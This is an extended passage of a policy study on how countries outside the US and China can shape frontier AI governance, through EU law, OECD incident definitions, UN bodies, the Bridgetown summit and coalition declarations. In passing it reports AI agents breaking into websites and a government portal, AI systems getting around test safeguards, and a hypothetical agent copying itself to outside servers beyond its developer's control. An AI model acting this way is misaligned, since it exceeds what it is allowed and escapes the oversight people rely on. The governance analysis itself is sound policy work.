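The EU hosts no frontier developer, but it can order American and Chinese companies to report incidents because they want to sell to its large, rich market. No other third country in the study has this power in force. The EU's law also influences countries that had no vote on it. Switzerland has hardly any rules of its own on general-purpose AI because, according to expert reviewers, it relies on the EU Act's reach beyond the EU's borders. One Chilean expert described the Chilean government's bill as closely modelled on the EU Act.

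Whether the EU sets terms for other countries depends on what compliance involves. Schwab and colleagues summarise two opposing arguments. One is that European standards need not spread, because a developer can sell the same model everywhere and write detailed documents only for Europe. The other is that companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice will follow it worldwide, because its safety measures apply to the model itself and building a separate model for each market would cost too much.

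Both arguments may be right about different duties. A company can easily send an incident report to Brussels and nobody else. OpenAI reported the German wiki to Brussels before it wrote to Services Australia about the portal. But when a company repairs a model's behaviour, users in Nairobi get the repair along with users in Paris. Other countries can therefore expect some of the safety that the EU demands, but they can't count on getting the information.

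The study offers little evidence that the EU is dictating law to other jurisdictions. They have often borrowed its category of high-risk systems, but only Korea has adopted anything like its separate class of general-purpose models. The EU influences them more directly through the OECD, whose terms bring European wording to countries that can't negotiate the original.

### Do common terms save small regulators money?

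The OECD's staff argue that governments should align their reporting systems now, because aligning them after each country has built its own would be costly and inefficient. The UN has also called for common terminology. Common terms could save a small regulator the work of drafting its own, and could let developers send it reports they had already written for someone else. Its two or three officials could also search other countries' cases for a product they were about to buy.

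Countries can use common terms without having to focus on the same harms. Sidhu and colleagues separate definitions, which determine who must report, from taxonomies, which sort cases into types. Conflicting definitions create difficulty for companies and regulators, but several taxonomies can coexist because each describes a different aspect of the same case. Kenya could use the OECD's definition of an incident and sort its cases under the African Union's categories of risk. It would lose little if the definition were broad enough to include those cases.

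Sharing incident reports helps only if there are reports to share, and most countries in the study don't require any. India's guidelines propose a national database where companies could report incidents without risking a penalty, in the hope that this would make them more open. This is an option for governments that lack the power to punish, and a small regulator would lose little by copying it, since few developers would fear its fines anyway. But a company could still choose not to report an embarrassing incident.

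An outside country gains nothing from an incident report that stays in a regulator's files. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) grades national reporting systems partly on whether they have formal arrangements for sharing information with other institutions or the public, and on whether officials have published records of real cases. Schwab and colleagues also found that none of the twenty jurisdictions has a body responsible for combining reports from different developers. If the same fault appeared in three companies' models, each company might report its own case, and nobody would be responsible for noticing the pattern. A common reporting form would make such patterns much easier to look for.

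### Kenya and the EU on the five tests

Kenya is a useful comparison with the EU because it has an AI strategy and a bill but no binding AI law. It can read the OECD's incident monitor and companies' answers under the Hiroshima reporting framework, which give it more information than it would have alone, but all of that information is public and much of it comes from the press. The EU receives reports directly from developers, and it can check what they say by demanding access to a model and paying specialists to test it. An incident definition and a reporting form don't give Kenya any technical means of doing this.

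The gap in authority is just as wide. Kenya's government has not yet set up the incident-reporting channel promised in its strategy, and the country's bill would create an AI commissioner with enforcement powers. The OECD's terms could make that bill easier to draft, but parliament would still have to pass it and the commissioner would have to persuade foreign companies to comply.

Kenya had no evident part in writing the OECD's definitions or the G7's framework, whereas the EU had a co-chair in the group that drafted the definitions. Kenya can still change the OECD's form, add mandatory fields or ignore the whole scheme without breaking any obligation, but this freedom has limited value while developers don't have to report to Kenya.

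Schwab and colleagues describe how such a country could rely on some of the EU's authority. It could keep its own database of serious incidents, using the categories of harm in the EU's Code of Practice, and share the cases with the AI Office, which could then question the developer or order it to fix the problem. Kenya might get results this way before its own bill passes, but it would have to record incidents in the EU's categories, and officials in Brussels would decide which cases to pursue.

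## The UN scientific panel, the Global Dialogue and the Bridgetown summit

Kenya had no vote on the OECD's definitions of an AI incident, but in the UN General Assembly its vote counts as much as that of the United States. In 2025 the Assembly created a panel of scientists to assess AI and a forum where every member state can discuss how to govern it. At a summit on AI safety that the UN and Barbados held in Bridgetown in November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop, within a year, a common framework for managing AI risks. The UN has given small states more opportunity to be heard than the OECD or the G7, but so far it has brought them little money and no access to unreleased models.

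### What resolution 79/325 created

UN member states promised a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI in the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital technology. The General Assembly set up both in August 2025 by adopting resolution 79/325 without a vote. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviews existing research and reports once a year. Under the plan described by UN News (2025), governments, companies and scientists then discuss the report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where they can also compare their practices.

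The secretary-general proposes the panel's 40 members and the General Assembly appoints them. They serve as individuals, not as government delegates, and no more than two may share a nationality. The members come from all five of the UN's regional groups, and the search for them covered 140 countries, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, co-chair the panel. With 40 seats for 193 states, most countries have no citizen on it.

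States agreed on the resolution more easily than on the panel's members. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the first members by 117 votes to 2, with 74 states abstaining or not voting. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the American delegation argued that the UN was exceeding its mandate. China and many American allies voted in favour.

Neither the scientific panel nor the Global Dialogue can make rules, inspect a developer or order anyone to hand over information, and both deal only with non-military uses of AI. The panel has a mandate of only three years, and the dialogue is authorized to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027.

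### The preliminary report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first findings, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026. The report covers seven areas, including economics, security, human rights and child safety. Its central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. It also describes a dilemma for governments, which need evidence before they act but may be too late if they wait until the evidence is clear.

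According to Tanner and colleagues' summary, the report found that the capacity of AI agents to carry out software tasks was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling the agents lagged behind. The report also documented links between severe mental health harms and chatbots' tendency to flatter and agree with their users. The United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China about 15 percent, and all other countries together about 10 percent.

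In a statement quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Bengio said science could not currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or in the hands of malicious users.

A free summary of the research from a panel with members in every region is useful to a ministry with one or two AI specialists, because its officials don't have to decide which of several conflicting foreign studies to believe. But a panel that reviews existing research can't tell them about a flaw that only a developer has seen, and an annual report is too slow to serve as a warning.

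The report contains no policy recommendations. The co-chairs argued that recommending policies would politicise the panel's work, and the resolution calls for reports that inform policy without prescribing it. Leaving out recommendations may help keep hostile governments from dismissing the science. But it also leaves the hardest step, working out what to require of a supplier once a ministry learns that safeguards are weak, to the countries least able to do it.

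In a critique listed by Tanner and colleagues, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and others argue that the preliminary report does not establish the panel's independence. Independence matters most to governments that can't check the panel's conclusions themselves.

### Languages and routes other than frontier models

In November, just before the Bridgetown summit, the panel issued a more practical brief on capacity-building. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary from the UN's innovation network, reports the panel's main finding as good news for poorer states: a country can benefit from AI without building frontier models. Applications designed for particular tasks in health and agriculture already have documented benefits. Other routes in the brief include national training programmes, shared computing and locally developed language resources.

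Buying access to a good model is not enough, because models perform much worse in many underrepresented languages, and users can get around the safety protections more easily in some languages with little digital text. The joint exercise that Singapore led in 2025 also found uneven safeguards. Panel member Vukosi Marivate, of the University of Pretoria, cited African languages and Caribbean creoles as examples of the performance gap, according to the German newspaper Berliner Zeitung. He also said that more than 1,000 languages already had the basis for catching up.

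The brief's remedy is for countries to work with native speakers to develop evaluation sets, which are collections of test questions with agreed answers. Suppose a Caribbean health ministry wants a chatbot to advise patients. Nurses and patients write a few hundred questions in the local creole, phrased as people would ask them, and doctors agree on what a safe answer must contain. Testers put the questions to the chatbot in creole and in English, and local reviewers grade both sets of answers. If the chatbot tells English speakers with chest pain to go to hospital but tells creole speakers to rest, the ministry has a reason to refuse it or demand a fix.

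A government can run such a test on a released product without asking the developer or the US government for special access, and it can reuse the questions on the next product. The test won't show whether the model could help someone attack a power station. But it covers a risk that foreign institutes are unlikely to check, and it requires nurses, doctors and native speakers more than supercomputers. The advice to build these question sets does more for a small state's technical capacity than anything else the UN has produced on AI so far.

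### Two days in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, chaired it. Tanner and colleagues describe it as the first international AI forum in which all 193 member states met with companies, civil society and researchers.

Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion of AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). This can't be literally true, because every member state had already been able to discuss the resolution that set up the meeting. He may have meant the major initiatives outside the UN. The figure is close to the 118 countries that had endorsed none of the seven initiatives in the 2024 count.

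Six months of consultations before the meeting brought in more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most of the others ranked safety first. The two priorities overlap, since a laboratory that can test a chatbot in Kiswahili serves both. But the ranking still matters for funding, because a donor concerned about catastrophic risk may pay for tests of frontier models before it pays for training in a provincial hospital.

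Guterres set out four priorities in Geneva, which IISD, a research institute that follows UN meetings, lists as safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. He also proposed a pledge on child safety, a guarantee of access to AI for developing countries, and a switch to renewable power for all AI data centres by 2030.

The meeting produced a summary by its co-chairs rather than an agreement negotiated by states. The co-chairs concluded that embedding human rights in AI governance would take practical steps, not just more declarations. They did not settle which steps should come first or who would pay for them. The meeting also did not commit anyone to a common framework, and Guterres was still asking states to start discussing one in November.

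Specialists who reviewed the summer's meetings two weeks later disagreed. More than one saw Geneva as the first real opportunity for governments in the Global South to shape AI governance. Others found the discussion abstract and the next steps unclear, partly because the UN was about to change its leader.

### The road to Bridgetown

In September, reporters asked Guterres whether the annual gathering of world leaders in New York would be the right moment for an AI summit. He said there was no time to prepare one properly, but that a serious summit would make sense at the right moment, according to an Associated Press report in the Jamaica Gleaner, *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026). The Bridgetown summit followed two months later.

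Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN technology envoy, told Goldberg in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation* that the summit's timing reflected growing concern after AI models hacked into websites, including public ones. At the Assembly in September, 135 countries mentioned AI in their speeches, up from about 50 a year earlier. Gill also wanted to move the debate beyond the frontier models of a few laboratories in the United States and China. He sees risks wherever people deploy AI without adequate safeguards or an understanding of local conditions.

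His view of risk is much broader than the definitions proposed for the US–China channel and would cover the creole-speaking patient with chest pain. The choice of host also fitted this view. Gill said that the countries most exposed to global problems should help shape the response instead of adapting to decisions made elsewhere.

More than 250 people took part, from governments, companies, safety institutes, universities and civil society. They included ministers from Norway and Finland, which had issued their own call for control of frontier models in September. One roundtable dealt with managing risk and the other with access, inclusion and languages. The organisers left military uses off the agenda, although Guterres repeated his demand for a ban on autonomous weapons.

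The UN had announced that states would not negotiate an outcome, so the main document, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, is a political appeal by the hosts. It urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Berliner Zeitung reports that it contains no firm financial commitments and that who will formally join it is still unclear.

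### The proposed framework

Guterres described his main proposal in two ways. Grenada Chronicle's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight* (2026) quotes him calling on states to develop a "globally inclusive and principles-based" framework for AI risk management within the next year. But he told reporters at the close that the hosts were calling on states to "begin discussions" on it. States could begin discussions at a single meeting, while developing the framework would require them to agree on a text.

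The framework would include:

- shared safety measures, standards and common approaches to testing;
- basic requirements for transparency;
- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models;
- greater openness about serious incidents and near misses;
- support so that every country can put the rest into practice.

Before the summit, Gill said of the framework, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation," as quoted in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Countries would use it to build their own safety institutions and could choose different rules as long as their tests and terms were comparable. Gill told Goldberg that the framework should also help governments deal with the risks that remain after these measures, for example by buying insurance or preparing for failures. A port authority that can't prevent a foreign agent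 from attacking its computers could still practise unloading ships without them.

Independent evaluation is the hardest part to reconcile with a voluntary framework. A UN evaluator would need access to unreleased models and staff able to test them. Even the British institute lost early access in 2026, and a new international body would have less to offer developers, at least at first. It could still evaluate open-weight models and released products, and publish the results for countries that have no institute of their own.

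Openness about near misses would help small states more, because it could reveal cases like the Medicare intrusion, which the European and Californian reporting laws probably miss. Berliner Zeitung says the proposal also covers reports of serious incidents across borders. A voluntary framework would not compel a company to report, but it could establish whom to notify and what the notice should contain.

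The one-year deadline leaves 193 states very little time to write definitions and testing methods, so the drafters would probably borrow from existing texts, such as the OECD's definitions and the testing guidance of the network that Britain coordinates. Small states would then vote on terms that others had written. They could still add what those texts leave out, but only if they brought their own wording.

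### Money, chips and centres

Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building. According to Berliner Zeitung, the target is about $3 billion in initial pledges, and the Call names no donor. If the fund reached its target and divided the money equally among the 118 countries outside the seven initiatives, each would receive about $25 million, enough to pay for an institute like Singapore's for roughly three years. But the fund is meant to support many kinds of skills and institutions, so testing would probably get only a small part of it.

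Participants in Bridgetown also proposed that governments, companies and philanthropies set up shared regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models. Several Caribbean states might share the cost of one data centre and divide its computing time. Researchers could use their share to adapt an open-weight model to a local language, or to test one before a ministry adopted it. They could not use it to run a closed model, which the developer keeps on its own computers. The pool would also depend on advanced chips, and the US government decides where American companies may export theirs.

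One part of the plan, the UN-supported Global Network for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building, already exists. Radio Generation's *UN chief warns AI development is outpacing safety regulations* reports from Guterres's opening speech that the network has 27 centres of excellence in five regions. That number doesn't show how many centres can test a model or how many officials they have trained. If even a few can build evaluation sets, states could start working with those centres without waiting for the fund.

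| Element | Position at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Exists; has published a preliminary report and a brief on capacity |
| Global Dialogue | Exists; has met once and may meet once more |
| Capacity-building network | Exists; 27 centres |
| Risk-management framework | Called for; no agreed text |
| Independent evaluation of advanced models | Called for; no international body with guaranteed access |
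| Reports of serious incidents and near misses | Called for; no duty to report to the UN |
| Regional computing pools | Proposed |
| Capacity-building fund | Proposed; target of about $3 billion, no named donor |

### Mottley's demands

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, argued that a state which cannot understand and regulate AI systems cannot protect its people, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report on the summit. In a public conversation with Guterres, she also supported making a developer pay if one of its agents hacks a bank in Barbados, and giving her government a "kill switch" to cut off access to a developer's models in an emergency. She said the power to stop a system had to be "a condition of the sale".

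Liability would give developers a financial reason to contain their agents and give victims a claim that doesn't depend on the company's goodwill. But the bank would have to show that the agent caused its loss, and the best evidence would be in the developer's logs abroad. The bank would then have to collect the money, and Italy's uncollected fine against Clearview AI shows how hard that can be even for a large European state. Barbados could require suppliers to carry insurance or leave a deposit in the country, but this would not cover a company that had never sold anything there.

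The switch has a similar limit. A condition of sale covers only systems that the government has bought, and it can usually stop using those anyway. The condition would be useful if it also let the government leave the contract without penalty, end the supplier's remote access and recover its data. It would not have helped Services Australia, which had not bought the agent that got into its portal. A developer also could not switch off an open-weight model that someone in Bridgetown was running on their own computer.

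Using the switch could also do harm. If hospitals relied on a model to schedule operations, they would need another scheduling method before the government cut off the model. Mottley's demand still points to an imbalance. In June 2026 an American order led Anthropic to withdraw two models from all its customers worldwide, while Barbados would be asking only for control over use within its own borders.

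Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, so a large developer would lose little by declining its terms. A standard clause would be harder to decline if dozens of governments used it, or if development banks required it in the projects they finance. Drafting the clause would take lawyers rather than computing power, and states could do it before they agreed on the rest of the framework.

### Washington and Beijing

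Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, spoke for the United States at the July dialogue and stressed AI adoption, economic growth and liberty. In September Trump called the threat that AI might destroy humanity "a HOAX", the Associated Press reported, but later that month he agreed with Xi to set up a channel for AI incidents. The United States therefore seems to object less to discussing AI risk than to discussing it in a body it doesn't control. It planned to send a senior diplomat to Bridgetown, so it has not boycotted the UN's work.

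The United States has also gathered supporters. In June, it and 34 other countries signed a joint statement favouring a pro-growth approach to AI. Third countries don't necessarily have to choose a side. That same month, El Salvador joined Pax Silica, the American-led partnership on AI supply chains, even though its ambassador was about to chair the Geneva dialogue.

China is friendlier to the UN but is also building an alternative. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025 and is likely to have its headquarters in Shanghai. A poor country might get training or computing from it sooner than from the UN's fund. But the host of a new organisation usually has a lot of influence over its staff, budget and agenda, so member countries could exchange one set of foreign terms for another.

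UN officials expected Chinese experts to attend the Bridgetown summit. Berliner Zeitung found no evidence that China or the United States had committed to the hosts' appeal. It also cited an article in which Gill and Renata Dwan recall that neither country had supported earlier central initiatives on AI safety.

The absence of the United States and China would damage some parts of the framework much more than others. Without them, an international evaluator could hardly count on seeing frontier models before release, and reports of incidents inside American or Chinese laboratories would depend on the companies. Other states could still agree on terms, build language tests, share computers and warn each other about failures in products they all use. In September Guterres said that the countries with the greatest AI capacity should make contact, exchange information and agree on common guardrails.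 That is a sensible way to reduce the danger, but it leaves the two governments to write the first draft of those guardrails.

### Is a voice worth much?

Guterres argues that the UN has the legitimacy to lead because it is the only body that represents the whole world. Some evidence suggests that universal membership changes what the institutions work on. Governments put capacity first in the consultations before Geneva. In the summer the panel planned briefs on the environment, child safety and how well governance instruments work, but the brief it published before Bridgetown dealt with capacity. The summit then gave half of its roundtables to access and languages. UN officials also favoured this change, so the sequence doesn't prove that small states caused it. However, the US–China channel has no comparable item on its agenda.

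The counterargument is that a body without money, access or binding force gives its members little more than a chance to speak. Guterres came close to conceding this in Bridgetown. He said that power was moving from states to a small number of companies and people, and that the institutions created after the Second World War, including the UN, were not adequately equipped for the shift.

Binding force may matter least of the three missing things. A UN definition of a serious incident could spread without binding anyone, as the OECD's has begun to do, and poor countries would have had a vote on it. It would spread more slowly if the EU and the United States ignored it.

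The lack of money and access is harder to overcome. A majority vote in the Assembly can't provide trained testers or make a developer hand over an unreleased model. Delegations with equal votes also differ in how well they can prepare. A foreign ministry with a large technology department can read 1,500 submissions and circulate amendments, while a mission with four diplomats has to choose which meetings to attend.

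Time is also short, because Guterres leaves office at the end of December. He plans to recommend the subject to his successor, whom the UN had not yet selected on the day of the summit. Gill expects governments to take up the ideas at the second Global Dialogue in May 2027, at a summit in Switzerland in June and at the G20 in Manchester in December. Of these, only the Global Dialogue is a meeting of all UN members, and it takes place five months after Guterres leaves.

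### Barbados on the five tests

Barbados now has a free scientific assessment and a brief that shows where models are likely to fail its population. Both are public, so they give it no confidential information. Barbados would hear of an incident through the UN only if someone chose to report it.

Barbados's technical means could improve soonest, through evaluation sets in its own creole and help from one of the 27 centres. The computing pool and the fund would add much more, but nobody has made pledges to either, so Barbados can't plan a budget around them.

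The UN has not changed countries' authority over AI. Barbados still needs its own legislation to make a developer liable, and its own contracts to secure a right to stop a system. A common framework could supply the wording and make it more embarrassing for a supplier to refuse.

Barbados has more say in the rules at the UN than it could have in any arrangement whose members are mainly rich states. It votes in the General Assembly, and by hosting the summit it helped raise the issues of languages, liability and computing with larger governments. But the UN so far has few rules on AI for it to influence.

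It is also completely free to differ, because it has accepted no obligations. That freedom would be at risk if donors later required recipients of the fund to adopt the framework's tests and definitions. Barbados and other small states could guard against this by asking, while the fund is still a proposal, that its charter let recipients spend the money on their own tests and categories.

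## Coalitions of states outside the United States and China

Third countries can also look for partners outside the UN. In September 2026 Norway and Finland launched a call for control of frontier models, and in November the French president, Emmanuel Macron, persuaded several governments and AI companies to sign a declaration on safety. These efforts have produced a common list of demands and some written promises from developers, but no means of enforcing them. Several of the governments with the most bargaining power have also joined Pax Silica, an American-led partnership with its own conditions.

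### The Norwegian–Finnish call

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched their appeal at the UN in New York on 21 September. The text, President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), cites recent cases of AI systems getting around test safeguards and into real computer systems. The leaders who signed it want:

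- companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory tests before release and independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks;
- governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation;
- UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

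Støre compared the institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). So far the resemblance is slight. The call creates no agency and sets no thresholds, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The call also directs its demand for mandatory tests at companies, which can only bind themselves. The signatories would have to pass laws at home to make a test mandatory for everyone.

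The 22 leaders who signed at the launch represented 20 states and the European Commission. Eleven of the states were European, from Iceland to Moldova. Kenya and South Africa were the only African signatories, and no Latin American or Caribbean country was represented. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign at the launch, though the call remained open for others to join. Guterres welcomed the call the same day and repeated its proposal for an institution, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026).

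### Macron's meeting and the Paris Call

On 9 November Macron brought together about 50 people, many by video, including the leaders of eight other countries, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, and the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that the French presidency presented the resulting Paris Call as the first declaration to gather commitments from companies for a coordinated international response. This somewhat overstates the declaration's novelty, since its text mentions the safety commitments that developers made at the Seoul summit in 2024.

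Official lists of the signatories differ. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society groups. The Dutch list, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), was published a day later. It adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits one company, Sakana AI. Its nine states are France and the eight countries whose leaders took part, so it may count participants as signatories. The three additional states may instead have signed later, since the declaration remained open.

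OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed Macron’s Paris Call. Google, Meta, China and the United States did not, although Bessent had joined the discussion (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, 2026).

The Paris Call is more detailed than the Norwegian–Finnish text, but it leaves many of the difficult decisions for later.

| Subject | What the signatories agreed | What remains open |
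|---|---|---|
| Testing | A common framework; non-sensitive results in a standard format and a public repository | When it starts; who decides which results are sensitive |
| Outside evaluators | Developers will support independent evaluation where "appropriate" | Who decides what is appropriate |
| Shutting models down | Developers will build ways to stop models under their control, even during training | Who, besides the developer, could order a shutdown |
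| Incidents | Sharing timely information on serious cyber and loss-of-control incidents, and on early signs of serious harm, has value | Whether a new mechanism would help, and what it would cover |
| Liability | Laws should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders | The rules themselves |

The declaration's line on early signs of harm could help third countries most. It might cover a case like the Medicare intrusion, because officials could reasonably treat an agent that breaks into a government server as an early sign of something worse. But the declaration doesn't require anyone to tell the country whose server was broken into.

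The promise to build shutdown mechanisms also falls well short of the switch that Mottley wants for Barbados, because developers would keep control of the mechanisms. Diario Huarpe's *Regulación de la IA* notes that no international authority could order a suspension. The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked enforcement power, and it contains no shared limits on acceptable risk.

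Developers had reasons to sign anyway. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told G7 leaders in June that countries needed an "international forum" to draw up guardrails, according to SecurityWeek. Clearer liability rules would also give companies more legal certainty, as the declaration mentions. The signatures therefore show that developers will accept general commitments they had some reason to want, but they are poor evidence that a coalition could make developers accept commitments against their interests.

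### Could a third country act as a go-between?

According to the brokerage argument, two rivals that can't verify each other's claims need intermediaries they both trust, and technically able states can gain influence by filling that role. Suppose an AI agent from a Chinese laboratory shuts down an American port and Beijing says it was an accident. Because the agent's logs might reveal how the model works, Chinese officials give them to Singapore's safety institute instead of to Washington. The institute's staff check whether anybody instructed the agent to attack, then tell Washington only the answer. In return, Singapore could ask both governments to include it when they send warnings to each other.

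The American and Chinese governments do have this problem, but they have agreed on a direct channel and have not announced a role in it for anyone else. In September the White House wanted to review American models before British testers saw them. Its position would have to change considerably before it gave an American developer's logs to a third country.

A go-between also has to be acceptable to China. In November Singapore, Britain, Japan and Australia all signed an American-led declaration about keeping AI technology away from "hostile actors", a phrase Chinese officials could easily take to mean China. Norway and Finland were not among its first signatories, but both are American allies in NATO. The states with the best testers tend to be close to the United States, which makes it harder for them to act as neutral go-betweens.

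A more modest version looks feasible now. A third country's institute can run the same tests on American and Chinese models and publish the results, as Britain's has done for cyber skills. It can test released models, so neither government has to share secrets. The public repository promised in Paris would be a natural place for the results. This would give a third country some influence over how the two powers measure AI, though probably not over what they do in an emergency.

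### Pooling computers and talent

Countries can also gain leverage by depending less on the United States and China. Scholars at the Brookings Institution have argued that middle powers must pool models and computing if they want to keep a choice. According to a memo published by Uppsala University (2026), a country that adopts foreign frontier systems risks restrictions on service, theft of its data and the loss of any control over the values built into those systems, while one that avoids them risks falling behind economically and militarily. The memo's third option is for mid-sized economies, which it calls "bridge powers", to combine their computing, energy, talent and data and build competitive models themselves.

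The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026 supports the diagnosis. A hospital group that relied on one of them would have welcomed a substitute, even a weaker one.

Whether a coalition could build a competitive model is less certain. According to *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025), existing and planned computers in Europe and other bridge powers could probably support frontier-scale development within a few years, but keeping up as the frontier moves would take much more investment. Bridge powers start from a low base of computing power, as the UN panel's figures showed, and much of the additional equipment would have to come from American chip designers, whose exports the US government can restrict.

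The blueprint also counts 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as people who come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. This is encouraging, but the 87 would include a Canadian who has worked in San Francisco for fifteen years, whom a multinational project would have to persuade to leave. According to the blueprint, researchers would come home for an inspiring vision. Some might, but they would also want ample computing power.

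The case for a shared model is stronger if the coalition only wants to keep an alternative available. A model that trails the frontier by a year could still schedule a clinic's appointments if an American service became unavailable. Open-weight models already provide some of this protection for free, but many of the best are Chinese, and their developers could stop releasing them. Coalition members could adapt a shared model to their own languages and decide who gets access. They could also start with something cheaper than a model, such as a joint team of evaluators, much as Argentina and Brazil have shared nuclear inspectors for decades.

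A poor country's position in such a project would depend on the terms of entry. Malawi has little computing power to contribute, but it could supply the recordings and texts from Chichewa speakers that a model needs to work in their language. If Malawi supplied these without a contract, it might later have to pay for a service built partly from its own data. It would do better to ask first for guaranteed access and a place on the committee that decides how the model is tested.

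### Too slow, or waiting for a crisis?

The analyst Anton Leicht, who considers Europe's enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile, thinks middle powers more broadly misjudge how fast AI is advancing and overrate the leverage that regulation gives them.

The evidence on pace favours him. At the rate of improvement that the UN panel reported, AI agents' capacity for software tasks would grow three- to eightfold in the year that Guterres has given states to develop a common framework. The Élysée's communiqué on the Paris Call has no timetable, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Diplomats can adjust by writing rules that don't depend on a particular model's abilities, such as a duty to report break-ins, but they will struggle to agree on capability thresholds that are still useful when the talks end.

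It is hard to judge how much leverage governments have over technology companies. Meta threatened to leave Nigeria after being fined there, and Australia could request answers from OpenAI but had no penalty ready. Europe did better, since OpenAI reported the hijacking of a German wiki to the Commission. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group in Berlin, thinks governments have more leverage than they use. In *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, a news agency report published by cash.ch, he says that negotiating a worldwide agreement would take years while companies carried on. He says the EU and the American government could instead enforce existing European law and laws against hacking, with prison terms for executives or fines in the billions.

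Spielkamp and Leicht both doubt slow diplomacy but draw opposite conclusions about regulation. The evidence so far fits a position between them. Europe's market has been enough to get a report from a developer, but that is much easier than collecting a billion-euro fine or changing how a company trains its models. Spielkamp's remedy poses a further problem for a country like Kenya, because the authorities he wants to act are in Brussels and Washington.

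Chatham House, the British foreign policy institute, argues that states will not reach agreement until there is a crisis, and that governments should prepare for one. Smaller shocks have already had some effect. Worry about Anthropic's Mythos model helped bring Washington back to talks with Beijing, and the summer's break-ins appear in the opening lines of the Norwegian–Finnish call. But those shocks led to a US–China channel and a set of non-binding texts. Nobody can know whether a larger shock would produce a treaty or a rush of national bans.

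Waiting for a crisis also carries a risk for third countries. In an emergency, governments tend to adopt whatever draft is ready, and the most powerful may not consult anyone. Nothing public suggests that the US government consulted other governments before its June order to Anthropic. Third countries that want their terms considered in the next crisis have to write them beforehand.

Signatories to the Norwegian–Finnish call want an institution to convene states when models cross certain thresholds, but they haven't said what those thresholds are. They could start by agreeing that ministers will meet within 72 hours if the institutes of two members confirm that an AI agent has copied itself to outside servers and its developer can't stop it. They could also name the officials to contact and decide in advance what to ask of the developer. None of this needs American or Chinese consent. These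 arrangements would be more useful if developers had already promised to answer the institutes' questions.

### Pax Silica and the price of alignment

These coalitions ask for conditions on AI, while the United States offers other states partnership in AI supply chains. It launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure chips, minerals, energy and other inputs to AI. Ten more signatories, including Chile, Kazakhstan, Germany and the European Union, joined at the 2026 summit, bringing the total to 24, according to The Daily Jagran's *India Joins US-Led Global Push To Protect AI Supply Chains*.

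On 15 November the United States and nine partners went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration. The partners were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The signatories share an understanding of which technologies and infrastructure are sensitive and agree to protect them together. The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026) quotes a passage on items whose theft or transfer to hostile actors would bring a military or intelligence advantage, or "undue economic leverage". News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) adds that the signatories want to depend less on particular suppliers where that dependence is excessive, and will set up working groups on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains and security. An American official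 expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign a week later.

A member receives a place in those working groups and a better chance of being treated as a safe destination for investment. The American announcement describes secure foundations on which partners can "innovate, invest, and grow", which falls well short of guaranteeing a supply of chips or early access to a model. In return, the member accepts a shared list of what it must protect and, in effect, from whom. If a working group added a type of chip-packaging software to the list, a company in Singapore that sells it to Chinese factories might lose those customers, even if Singapore's government saw no danger in the sales.

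The United Arab Emirates shows what a close partner of the United States can gain, though membership in Pax Silica can't explain all of it. The plan for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi dates from Trump's visit in 2025, before Pax Silica existed. The country joined the partnership early in 2026, and in April it and the United States held the first meeting of a working group on accelerating AI. It brought more money and energy to the relationship than most states can.

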